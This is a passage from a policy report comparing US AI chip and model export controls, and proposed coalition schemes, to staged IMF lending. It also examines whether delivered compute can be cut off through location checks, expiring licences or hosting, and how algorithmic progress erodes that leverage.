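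## Chip-export arrangements that already attach conditions to compute

The nearest equivalent to IMF lending for computing power, or compute, is the way the United States has controlled other countries' access to advanced AI chips and models since January 2025. It has tried national caps, individual licences, priority for approved sellers and a coalition of trusted partners. These arrangements are too recent to have a long record of compliance, but they show which parts of a staged scheme a government has been willing to use.

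### Why one government can ration AI chips

A few companies, chiefly Nvidia, design the chips that train large AI models, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of them. Production depends on American technology, so the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) claims authority over these chips even when they are made abroad. BIS can therefore require a licence to ship them from Taiwan to Malaysia. China's Huawei sells rival chips, but *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an early 2025 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, put the company at least one to two generations behind.

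BIS measures chips by total processing performance, or TPP, so it can set a limit for a company or a whole country as a single number and convert that limit into a number of chips. Nvidia's H100, a standard AI chip at the time, has a TPP of about 16,000.

### The Diffusion Rule's rising allowances

The Biden administration used this unit in the most detailed scheme so far, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which it published in its last week in office. The framework, usually called the Diffusion Rule, divided the world into three tiers.

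- **Top tier:** 18 partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan. Their companies could generally import chips without a licence if they certified that they would follow certain rules.
- **Middle tier:** most other countries. Each could install up to 790 million TPP by the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.
- **Bottom tier:** Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS presumed that it would refuse them.

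The middle-tier cap was a single total for the three years, so a country that used it up in 2025 would have to wait until 2028 for more. Small orders, up to about 1,700 H100s a year for each buyer, didn't count towards it.

A middle-tier country could get more chips in two ways. If its government promised to protect the chips, BIS could as much as double the country's cap. A data center company could also apply to become a validated end user, which meant passing a review by the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. An approved company had its own allowance in each country where it operated, separate from the national cap, and this allowance rose over time.

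| Quarter | Company's allowance in one country (million TPP) | Approximate H100s | Share of 2027 level still to come |
|---|---|---|---|
| First of 2025 | 633 | 40,000 | 88% |
| Last of 2025 | 1,583 | 100,000 | 69% |
| Second of 2026 | 2,690 | 170,000 | 47% |
| Last of 2026 | 4,273 | 270,000 | 16% |
| First of 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 0% |

This looks a lot like a loan paid in stages. The first step was an eighth of the total, close to the one-ninth of its loan that Sri Lanka received when its program began, and the later steps were larger than the early ones. BIS chose the amounts to keep each company's cluster about 12 months behind the size needed to train the most advanced models. It also said it wanted the caps to push companies towards the security standards for approval.

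Those standards were demanding. CSIS counted 19 requirements for companies from the top tier, including rules on vetting staff, reporting where chips were installed and disposing of old ones. A middle-tier applicant also had to disclose its dealings with governments and militaries in the bottom tier, and CSIS expected officials to look closely at whether it was reducing its reliance on Chinese suppliers. Data security had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest level of the US government's standard for cloud services, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

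Unlike IMF payments, which stop if the Board does nothing, the allowance under the Diffusion Rule rose on a fixed date and would have kept rising unless BIS acted against the company. The four departments planned an annual review to set allowances for later years, but the rule didn't tie those allowances to a company's record. An official who wanted to punish a breach would have had to start a dispute with the company and probably with its host government. In the small model, that would tend to lower q, the chance that a breach stops the benefit.

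Under the rule, companies from top-tier countries could also place no more than 25 percent of their AI computing power outside that tier, and no more than 7 percent in any one country outside it. American companies had to keep at least half of theirs in the United States. A company with chips equal to a million H100s could therefore install the equivalent of at most 70,000 in Malaysia, regardless of Malaysia's conduct.

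### What the middle tier objected to

The middle tier grouped India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland with Yemen. It also included Poland and the Baltic states, which are NATO members, and CSIS expected them to resent their placement bitterly. Malaysia had the most to lose. Its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027, though much of this was for Chinese tenants. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts.

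The complaint was partly about status, but CSIS also objected on practical grounds that these countries' plans would depend on Washington's goodwill while Washington deliberately kept them a generation behind. A middle-tier country could earn a larger allowance, but CSIS saw no way for it to reach the top tier. CSIS warned that such countries might together build a less advanced but independent supply of AI, or rely more on freely available models, many of them Chinese.

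CSIS was predicting how governments would react, and some of those governments stood to gain from the rule. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and several Central Asian countries had needed a licence for any advanced chip, and the rule would have let them import a fixed amount more easily.

CSIS also argued that the caps would shrink. At its conversion rates, 50,000 H100s equal about 13,200 of Nvidia's later GB300 chips. The two sets of chips do the same amount of computing, so a capped country would not lose computing power, but it would fall behind countries without a cap because chip performance doubles about every two years. A fixed cap is therefore a weak reward for several years of good conduct, though the rising company allowances partly corrected for this.

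The Trump administration told BIS officials in May 2025 not to enforce the rule, just before companies had to start complying. *BIS Reverses Course On AI Diffusion Rule, Issues Targeted Guidance* (Swanson, 2025) reports that BIS said the rule burdened industry, stifled innovation and caused tension with countries given "second-tier" status. The new administration favoured lighter regulation in general, so BIS's account isn't strong evidence that foreign objections ended the rule. No company ever had to meet the conditions, so the rule also provides no evidence on whether rising allowances secure compliance.

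### The Gulf agreements

Older export controls stayed in force after the United States rescinded its AI Diffusion Rule. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* notes that exporters still needed licences for most of the Middle East. The United States could therefore still withhold licences when it announced AI partnerships with the UAE and Saudi Arabia that same month.

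The announced totals were much larger than the first approvals. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary plan to let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. About a fifth would go to G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, and the rest to American companies building data centers there. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, if they met security and reporting requirements. G42's allowance was about a third of its planned share for one year. At CSIS's conversion rate, 35,000 GB300s are equal to about 133,000 H100s, a third more than the Diffusion Rule would have allowed an approved company in one country at the end of 2025.

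When chips are released through separate licences, the provider decides each time whether to release more, as the IMF does at each loan review. Unlike IMF borrowers, however, the Gulf governments had no published schedule showing what the next licence would contain or what they had to do to get it.

The Gulf agreements provide some evidence that conditions on chip exports change recipients' conduct. Under American pressure, G42 said in late 2023 that it would phase out Chinese hardware, well before it received its licence. This resembles a prior action, the kind of condition that worked best in the IMF cases, although G42 also had other reasons to drop its Chinese suppliers, since it wanted American partners and investors. In the autumn of 2025, the press reported that the Commerce Department had held up chips for the UAE until the Emirati government made firm plans for matching investment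 in the United States. If so, withholding the chips worked, but it secured investment for the United States rather than safer use of the chips.

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, said the partnerships could tie Gulf data centers to American technology and security standards. But without effective oversight and continuing American leverage, it said, the Gulf states could end up with American chips while pursuing policies that worked against American interests.

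### A program that screens the sellers

The American AI Exports Program, which began in October 2025, puts most of its conditions on the companies that sell the technology. In a press release of 16 March 2026, *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase*, the U.S. Department of Commerce invited groups of companies to propose complete packages of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications. Some groups would have a standing offer for any approved foreign buyer, and others would form for a particular deal.

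*Commerce Dept Solicits Proposals for AI Exports Program* (Edwards, 2026) describes a two-step review. Officials first check that a proposal is complete, and several departments then evaluate it. The Secretary of Commerce makes the final choice. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program*, the main tests include cybersecurity, controls on how buyers use the technology, and American content. The department presumes that American content is sufficient if it makes up at least 51 percent of the hardware's value. Proposals also have a better chance if they target a country that might otherwise buy from China.

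On 16 November 2026 the department approved the first 33 groups with standing offers, according to IT之家's *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program, because the administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

Approval gives a group faster licence reviews, help from American diplomats and priority for government finance. The sellers can lose these advantages, but the buyer's government has made no commitments under the program that a later review could test. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) argued that the administration should use the program to serve foreign policy instead of approving deals that companies would make anyway. The small model supports this, since a benefit the buyer would get anyway adds nothing to what it could lose.

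### Access to models, cut off and restored

A provider can also control access to the AI models that run on the chips. In June 2026 US export controls were blocking allied countries from using Fable and Mythos, two of the most capable models from the American company Anthropic. The administration lifted them on 30 June. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* reports that Anthropic then went ahead with plans to offer Mythos to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access whenever it saw fit.

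This is the clearest case here of a government withholding something that close allies wanted, and it shows that a government can restore remote access quickly. But the restriction didn't work like a missed tranche, because Axios mentions no step that an ally could have taken to end it. The European Union didn't offer one either. A European Commission spokesperson welcomed more talks on access but said that European laws were "not up for negotiation". An Emirati official, Omran Sharaf, told Axios that partners should help design such controls instead of having them imposed.

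The EU had joined the American-led coalition Pax Silica a week before the controls ended. There is no evidence that the two events were linked, and the administration had kept the controls in place while it was signing up European members.

### A coalition without terms

Pax Silica is the closest thing to an AI coalition with members. The United States launched it in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, minerals and energy for AI. By June 2026 it had more than 20 members, including India, Japan and the EU, according to *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (The National, 2026). Estonia joined as an observer, so it has at least one grade below full membership (Mussa, *Эстония присоединилась к возглавляемой США инициативе Pax Silica*, 2026).

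Members of Pax Silica expect practical benefits. In The National's *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica to boost AI goals* (2026), the UAE minister Saeed Al Hajeri said that membership would speed up American security reviews of Emirati investments and give the country access to technology that many others lacked. In June the coalition's American organiser, Jacob Helberg, announced faster processing for partners' AI-related cargo passing through Panama. The United States could suspend these benefits, but it has published no conditions for doing so. ABC Color's *La alianza de EE.UU. para suministros de IA frente a China crece* (2026) described the coalition in June as resting so far on declarations of principle.

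On 15 November ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Singapore and the UAE, signed the next declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) prints in full. They agreed on which technologies and infrastructure need protection and resolved to set up working groups, but they still set no test dates, no review of members' conduct and no procedure for suspending a member.

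The day after Singapore signed, BIS released a rule requiring licences for advanced chips going to Singapore.

### The November 2026 rule

The new rule covers Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had decided that chips sent there had a "higher-than-normal risk" of ending up elsewhere, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). BIS will decide on each licence separately. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that BIS will consider how well a country's own export controls work and whether its government helps enforce the American ones. The government can affect both, so a country could in principle earn easier access. The Secretary can add countries to the list, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026).

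The licence requirement doesn't apply to chips going to companies with American headquarters, as long as the supplier reports each month. A Malaysian company would therefore need a licence for chips that an American competitor could install in the same country without one. This favours hosted compute, which the host country uses but doesn't own.

A second part of the rule concerns Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad because they can't buy the chips. Anyone supplying a data center needs a licence if it will give companies from China or another embargoed country access to more than 12 million TPP, the power of about 750 H100s. The requirement also covers chips already installed if the data center later starts providing such access. Data centers that already provide it have 90 days to get a licence. If the rule took effect on 19 November as scheduled, the deadline is 17 February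 2027.

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that a week earlier Malaysia's trade minister had said that data centers would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. The government may have wanted to avoid American restrictions, but it could also have been worried about its electricity supply. The announcement did not keep Malaysia off the list. Governments that tolerate evasion also face the threat of import restrictions under the rule, so the United States could punish a country through trade as well as by withholding chips.

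The legal basis for the rental controls is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says BIS had earlier advised companies that selling computing power as a service fell outside its rules. BIS had also supported a bill that would give it authority over these services, but Congress has not passed it. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) adds that BIS now says its rules have banned such rentals since 2023. Companies can't have changed their conduct to meet a condition they didn't know about, and a successful lawsuit would remove the threat.

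### How the arrangements compare

| Arrangement | What comes in stages | Who decides | Main condition | What the US withheld | Change in the recipient's conduct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Rule | Approved companies' allowances | BIS and three other departments | Security standards | Nothing, since it never enforced the rule | None to observe |
| Gulf agreements | Chips, one licence at a time | Commerce Department | Security, reporting and, reportedly, investment | Some chips for a few months, according to press reports | G42 turned away from Chinese hardware; the UAE planned investments |
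| Exports program | Nothing for the buyer's government | Commerce Department, after consulting others | Standards for sellers | No known case | Not a condition of the program |
| Fable and Mythos controls | Nothing; access is on or off | Commerce Department | The department's own judgment | Access, until 30 June 2026 | The EU refused to bargain over its laws |
| Pax Silica | Nothing | No reviewing body | Signing a declaration | Nothing under its terms | No commitment specific enough to test |
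| November 2026 rule | Chips, one licence at a time | BIS | Export controls and help with enforcement | Too early to say | Malaysia announced disclosure rules beforehand |

An IMF arrangement sets out future payments in advance and makes each one depend on a review. The two most promising chip-export designs each have only one of these features. The Diffusion Rule set out years ahead what companies would receive, but didn't make each increase depend on a review. The licences for the Gulf and the five countries require a new decision each time, but the recipient can't see what good conduct will earn it later.

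The only signs of changed conduct come from countries and companies that needed licences. This is encouraging for a staged scheme, but there are only two or three such cases, and each recipient had other reasons to change its conduct.

### Control, wide export and leverage

American officials disagree about whether exporting more chips strengthens or weakens the US position. In the Diffusion Rule, BIS argued that every large cluster abroad adds to the risk of theft or diversion, and that slower release gives governments time to understand each generation of models before it spreads. Helberg, speaking for the Trump administration in June 2026, said governments should approach AI through opportunity instead of restriction. In remarks that CSET cites, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wanted the whole world to run on American chips, cloud services and algorithms.

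The case for wide export is partly commercial and partly about leverage. The argument is that a country that builds its hospitals and ministries around American systems would find it hard to switch, and that one America refuses will buy from China. CSIS expected middle-tier countries to try to reduce their dependence on Washington. An executive at Cohere, a Canadian AI company that sells to governments, told Axios that they would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". His company would gain from this, so he isn't neutral.

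The United States now attaches conditions even to chip sales to China. In August 2025 President Trump said that he would let Nvidia and AMD sell certain chips there in return for 15 percent of the revenue. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then replaced the presumption of refusal for some chips with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register limit shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the amount sold for use in the United States, and require buyers to screen their remote customers. CSET criticised the revenue deal for giving up leverage in return for money, with little oversight of what the buyers did.

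In the small model, both sides of this debate are partly right, because the total amount of compute and the timing of deliveries are separate choices. If the provider offers compute worth only 8 at each stage, less than the usual cost of 12 for meeting the conditions, the country does better by ignoring them every time, even if a breach is certain to end the supply. A provider can avoid this risk of a tight cap by offering more compute, but it keeps its leverage only if it spreads out the deliveries, as the IMF does with its loans.

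Chinese chips weaken that leverage, just as an outside lender weakens the IMF's. CSET warned that China was quickly improving its chips and expanding its cloud services, so the leverage may not last through a staged agreement.

The provider's own policy changes may do as much damage. A country has little reason to comply if it expects to lose the benefit anyway, whether through bad luck or a new administration. Singapore has had to plan around a cap announced in January 2025, its withdrawal four months later, and a licence requirement in November 2026. The last may reflect how well Singapore prevented smuggling, but the first two had little to do with its conduct at the time.

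## Whether compute can be withheld once it has been delivered

Export controls mostly govern future shipments, but a coalition also needs to know what it can stop after the chips have arrived. Once the IMF has paid a tranche, it can get the money back only by waiting for repayment. A coalition's ability to cut off compute depends on whether the member has bought chips, holds a licence to run them, rents time on someone else's machines or uses a finished model.

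### How compute differs from money for the provider

Loan money is gone once a government spends it, but a chip keeps computing for years. If the provider can switch off chips it supplied earlier, a member that breaches the agreement loses their remaining use as well as the next tranche. Suppose a member has received four of five tranches, each worth 20, and the chips in those four have on average half their useful life left. If the member owns the chips outright, it can lose only the last 20. If the provider can cut them off, the member can also lose the 40 of value left in them, for a total of 60. This matters most after the fifth delivery, when the provider has no more tranches to withhold and its leverage depends on being able to cut off the chips it has already supplied.

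A compute supplier can also lose less by refusing than the IMF does. A chip seller has usually been paid already, so it has no outstanding loan to protect, and while demand is strong it can sell the withheld chips to someone else. A data center's owner can likewise find a new tenant. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that in April a Malaysian landlord ended its contract with Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, and reallocated 68.4 megawatts of capacity. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

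Chips with an expired licence sit idle in the member's own building, where nobody else can use them. The provider would gain only a reputation for firmness by keeping them off, so it would probably be tempted to relent.

### Four forms of compute

The times in the last column are rough, since they depend on how much capacity rival suppliers have to spare.

| Form | What stops on the day of suspension | What the recipient keeps | Time to find a substitute |
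|---|---|---|---|
| Chips sold outright | Later shipments, and perhaps repairs and software support | Every installed chip and everything made with it | None needed until the chips age, perhaps two or three years |
| Chips under a renewable licence | Nothing at first; computing stops when the current licence runs out | The hardware, the data and the trained models | Many months, unless it can break the licence |
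| Hosted compute | Use of the machines, within hours | Whatever it has copied out | Weeks for small jobs, a year or more for a large cluster |
| Access to a model | Use of the model, within minutes | Past outputs and the software built around the model | Days, if a slightly weaker model will do |

The forms of compute access that a provider can cut off fastest are mostly also the quickest to replace. A country that loses access to a model can switch to another within days, but nobody can build it a large data center in that time. Licensed chips and large blocks of hosted compute would give the provider the most leverage, because it could cut them off fairly quickly and the member would struggle to replace them.

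A government can claim legal control over chips after they are delivered, as the United States did in its November 2026 rule, but only the operator can turn the machines off. The Vanguard USA reports that operators who don't get a required licence for their existing Chinese customers in time face restrictions on future exports. Control over delivered chips therefore depends on the threat of withholding future ones, which is weaker against an operator that needs no more chips.

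A provider's leverage over hosted compute depends heavily on where the machines are. A provider that keeps them at home can close a member's account, and the member cannot stop it. But many governments want the data center on their own soil, where they control the building and the power supply. According to *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024), advocates of tight control warn that a host government could steal trained models, or seize the whole site if it thought a major breakthrough was close. The precedents include Egypt's seizure of the Suez Canal in 1956 and the nationalization of Western oil interests in Iran and Saudi Arabia.

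A host that wanted newer chips would hesitate to seize the equipment, because seizure would probably end all further supply. But a provider with billions of dollars of equipment in a member's territory would also be reluctant to suspend that member.

### What nobody can recall

Suspending a member's access to compute stops its future work but leaves it with the results it already has. A trained model is a file that its owner can copy, and running it usually takes far fewer chips than training it did. A member that used its first tranches to train a good model would still have the model after losing the chips. A provider of hosted compute could refuse to let trained models leave its machines, but a member would then own very little of what it had paid for. Few governments would want to train sensitive models on those terms.

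American officials seem to have recognised that they have to control compute before it is used for training. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), the November rule also requires a licence when someone uses the rented chips to train models for companies from China and other embargoed countries.

A coalition member can also keep some of the benefit of using someone else's model after its access ends. In distillation, a developer trains a new model on the outputs of an existing one, which takes much less compute than training from scratch. *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress*, an essay from the research group Epoch AI, gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the capabilities of an older language model, BERT, using about 3 percent of BERT's training compute. Both models are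 small by current standards. A provider can watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, but it can't take back the outputs they already have.

Skills are at least as hard to control. Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, contrasts physical chips with know-how, which spreads through conversation and imitation. She notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model little more than four months after OpenAI released o1, and that R1 performed about as well. Engineers who have spent two years running a large cluster will be better at using whatever chips they get next, so a suspension takes less away from a member that has learned a lot from the early tranches.

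### Old chips fall behind

The compute a member keeps becomes less useful for competing over time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If that continues, a member that has enough compute to match today's largest training run and receives no more would manage a fifth of the largest run next year and 4 percent the year after.

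Faster chips explain only part of this growth. If chip speed doubles every two years, it grows about 1.4 times a year, so most of the fivefold increase must come from using more chips and running them for longer. A member whose deliveries stopped would miss out on both faster chips and additional ones.

Later tranches become more valuable to a member that wants to stay near the AI frontier, which helps the provider keep its leverage. This holds only if the provider promises growing numbers of latest-generation chips, rather than a fixed amount of processing power like the Diffusion Rule's national caps.

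### Better algorithms stretch the same chips

Improvements in algorithms and training data work in the other direction, because they let a member do more with the chips it already has. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast this happens. They placed 179 models on a single scale of capability using results from 38 benchmarks, and then fitted the relationship:

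C = k ln F + b

C is a model's capability, F is the compute used to train it, and b is the quality of its algorithms and data. The constant k is how much capability rises with compute. To estimate k, the researchers used three families of Meta's Llama models, because models in the same family share a training recipe and differ mainly in size. k averaged 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

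The estimates range from no improvement to a factor of 50, mainly because k is hard to estimate. The Llama 2 models alone imply a factor of 4, and the Llama 3.1 models a factor of 20. When Ho and colleagues looked at the models with the best algorithms of their time instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to 9.

The table compares this with other estimates. The last column applies each estimate to a hypothetical case in which a dangerous capability takes 100 times more training compute than a suspended member has.

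| Estimate | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range | Years until the member's chips suffice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egan, from earlier research | 2.8 times | Not given | 4.4 |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026*, from a 2024 study | Not given | 2–6 | 2.6–6.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, most capable models | 6 times | 1–50 | 2.6 |
| Ho and colleagues, best algorithms | 9 times | 3–40 | 2.1 |
| Epoch AI, author's best guess | 10 times | 2–50 | 2.0 |
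| MIRI, author's expectation | 20 times | 2–200 | 1.5 |

The last estimate, from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) by a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is of how quickly later developers can catch up with a capability that someone else has already reached. This is the relevant case for a suspended member. The 60× figure depends on subjective weights, and the median of the same data is 16×.

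These estimates are less independent than they look, since several rely on Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI found published estimates of the yearly reduction ranging from a factor of 1.1 to a factor of 300. It called the evidence shoddy but still thought a reduction of several times a year was likely. Even a slow reduction is a problem for a coalition that wants to keep a capability from a member permanently. At a factor of 2 a year, the member in the invented case reaches the capability in under seven years without receiving another chip, and at a factor of 50 it takes about 14 months.

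A member with a fixed stock of chips may progress more slowly than these averages, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes a hypothetical method that doubles efficiency at 10^15 operations and improves it a thousandfold at 10^25. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that methods of this kind account for most of the measured gains. It suggests that a decade of progress may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold for runs of 10^16 operations, compared with an earlier estimate of 22,000-fold overall. If so, part of the measured progress came from companies moving to larger runs, which a suspended member couldn't do.

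This does limit the catch-up estimates, but it is a fairly weak protection. Runs of 10^16 operations are tiny. At ordinary efficiency, 750 H100s could perform close to 10^24 operations in a month, and the gains should be much larger at that scale. Epoch AI also points out that the study's experiments stopped at 10^18 operations, so its conclusions about today's models are extrapolations. Better data probably also explains much of the progress, and a member can use it at any scale.

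Running a finished model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of a given level of benchmark performance has been falling by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Competition and better hardware caused some of that fall, and a suspended member would not benefit from them.

A suspended member can fall steadily behind the leaders and still become more dangerous each year. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) distinguishes two effects of gains in compute efficiency. The access effect lets smaller actors reach a capability that once needed a huge budget, while the performance effect lets the largest actors use the same gains to move further ahead.

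Withholding compute is therefore more useful as a penalty than as a barrier. It puts a member that wants to compete at a disadvantage, which grows as the member's chips age. If the worry is a fixed level of capability, such as enough to give real help with making a biological weapon, suspension mainly gives others time to prepare defences.

### Checking where chips are

A provider that wants to keep some hold over chips it has sold first has to know where they are. In the leading method, a server in a known place sends a signal to a chip and waits for an authenticated reply. No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur within 4 milliseconds can't be more than 600 kilometres away, which rules out China. A slow reply proves much less, because a congested network also causes delay.

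Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* reports successful demonstrations of location verification on Nvidia's H100. Satellite positioning is less suitable because people can fake the signals, and the signals often don't get through a data center's walls, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

Delay-based checks moved from demonstration to commercial use within about a year. By December 2025 Nvidia had built such a check as an optional software update, according to Reuters' *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025). By November 2026 it reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join its monitoring system, Fleet Intelligence, to become official partners. Partners get preferred access to new chips, so Nvidia was using future supply to gain oversight of chips it had already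 sold.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to newer cloud companies everywhere outside the United States, and that the system covers more than 100,000 chips. According to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), each chip carries a digital certificate from the factory, and the software collects data such as temperature, power use and network delay, signs the data with the certificate and sends it to Nvidia for checking.

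American law doesn't yet require any of this. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would mandate location checks (Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). In November it was one of three chip-security bills that the Senate might add to its annual defence bill. Nvidia's trade association had called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia staff had privately told him they could do it (Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026)). Nvidia didn't comment on his account, but its new requirement less than three weeks later makes the claim of infeasibility hard to defend.

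The check may not be secure against a determined government, because it relies on a secret key inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access might extract this key. A computer in the approved building could then use a copy of the key to respond in place of a chip that had been removed. Tee and Happel propose identifying each chip by small physical differences instead. Their method recognised chips with up to 100 percent accuracy, but only in small tests.

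A coalition would want to verify more than a chip's location. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), from the AI policy think tank IAPS, separates checks on where a chip is from checks on who uses it and for what. A chip can sit in the approved building while a banned customer rents it or the member trains a model it promised not to train.

### Licences that expire

A location check can't stop a chip from working. ynet's *מה אנבידיה לא מספרת?* cites a September 2026 study in which CSET judged the delay-based method the most effective and economical but noted that it reveals smuggling only after it has happened. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in early 2027 that would require chips to have a valid licence to run.

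*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes how such a licence could work. Each chip receives a budget of operations and counts them as it runs. Once it has used up the budget, it shuts down or slows severely until an outside authority renews the licence. The authority can suspend a member by not renewing, so it doesn't need to be able to send commands to chips that the member has disconnected.

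The size of the budget determines how quickly suspension takes effect. If each licence covers 90 days of full use, a member suspended at a random moment has 45 days left on average, perhaps enough to finish a training run. The member could make the remaining budget last longer by saving it for its most important work. Weekly renewals would greatly shorten this delay, but a technical fault at the licensing authority could then stop a compliant member's chips within days.

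Technology for locking delivered chips is much less mature than location checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that firmware updates might add licences to current chips, but that these are very unlikely to hold against a state. Cameras and tamper-evident seals could help if the member lets inspectors in. Protection built into the hardware would be stronger, but manufacturers would first have to design it and then replace the chips in use. Any such lock is hardest to enforce against a state that physically possesses the chips, as coalition members would. In late 2026, a coalition that needed to be able to cut off compute after providing it would do better to host the chips itself.

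### The objection to a foreign off-switch

Recipients have strong reason to object to licensed chips, because a government that ran its tax office and hospitals on them would depend on another government's continued approval. The provider could refuse a renewal over an unrelated trade dispute, or a new administration could change the terms. A hostile power that broke into the licensing system could shut down every member's chips at once.

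Nvidia makes a similar argument with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, published by CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, replies that the bill's text rules out any reading that would require a kill switch. That answer is fair for location checks, but a coalition that wants expiring licences can't use it, because the purpose of those licences is to make it possible to stop the chips.

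A coalition could instead limit how it uses this power by publishing the grounds for refusing a renewal, having several members decide together, giving notice, and exempting essential services. But the member could copy its models during the notice period or hide other work under the exemption, and a friendly member could block a joint decision to suspend it.

Providers can cut off hosted compute too, yet governments and companies rent it every day. Buyers object to licences partly because they expect to control a product they have paid full price for. A lower price or a lease might make the terms easier to accept. Some governments will still want an alternative, and Egan reports that even close American allies have called for compute from other suppliers.

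### Substitutes

Chinese chips are the most obvious alternative. CSET cites a report that Huawei's Ascend 910C runs finished models at 60 percent of the H100's performance. At CSIS's conversion rate, a member would need about six 910Cs to replace one GB300. This estimate is rough because CSIS converted processing power rather than speed at running models. Still, it suggests that switching would be expensive but possible.

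Supply may be a bigger obstacle than quality. In late 2024, Winter-Levy thought China was unlikely to export many advanced chips because it couldn't make enough for itself. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Huawei allegedly used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from TSMC. This suggests that Huawei's output depended partly on a supplier the United States can pressure. As China builds its own production, the outside offer will probably improve soonest for running models, which needs fewer cutting-edge chips than training the largest ones.

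Smuggling is the other source of chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced routes into China through universities and Southeast Asian trading companies. It identified $13.4 million worth of Nvidia chips moved along regional routes between 2022 and 2025. It also linked $4.6 billion of hardware purchases to the company Megaspeed, but those purchases aren't evidence that the chips reached China. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. The total is therefore very uncertain, and China's size and resources make it a poor guide to what a smaller country could obtain. A coalition would also create a new route, because members in good standing could pass chips to a suspended member.

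A member that loses access to a closed model can turn to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In May 2026 Edwards and Emberson estimated that these trail closed models by about four months. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* adds that frontier performance becomes available on consumer hardware within a year. Withholding model access alone would therefore set most members back a few months, unless the model could do something no open model could.

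But a published model is useful only to someone with chips to run it. A member with its own data center could load one within days of a suspension, while a member that relied on the provider for both its models and its hosted compute would have to find new machines first.

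## Proposals for staged compute and a worked schedule

A coalition that could cut off compute would still have to decide when each member receives it and what the member must do first. Most published proposals mainly cover the rules for joining and expulsion, and contain little detail about the years of membership in between.

### Compute in return for commitments

In *Chips for Peace*, O'Keefe (2024) proposed that the United States and its democratic allies offer other states a package of three commitments. Members would regulate their own most advanced AI developers, share the benefits of safe AI with states that would otherwise miss out, and use tools such as export controls to keep dangerous systems from non-members. The benefits might include subsidised access to models, reserved capacity for running them, or cash. A member that broke the rules would risk expulsion, which would cut it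 off from advanced AI hardware and software.

O'Keefe saw that a recipient could leave the agreement and keep the compute and trained models it already had, so he wanted benefit-sharing that was "robust to their defection". He called for technical and political tools to achieve this but did not suggest a delivery schedule.

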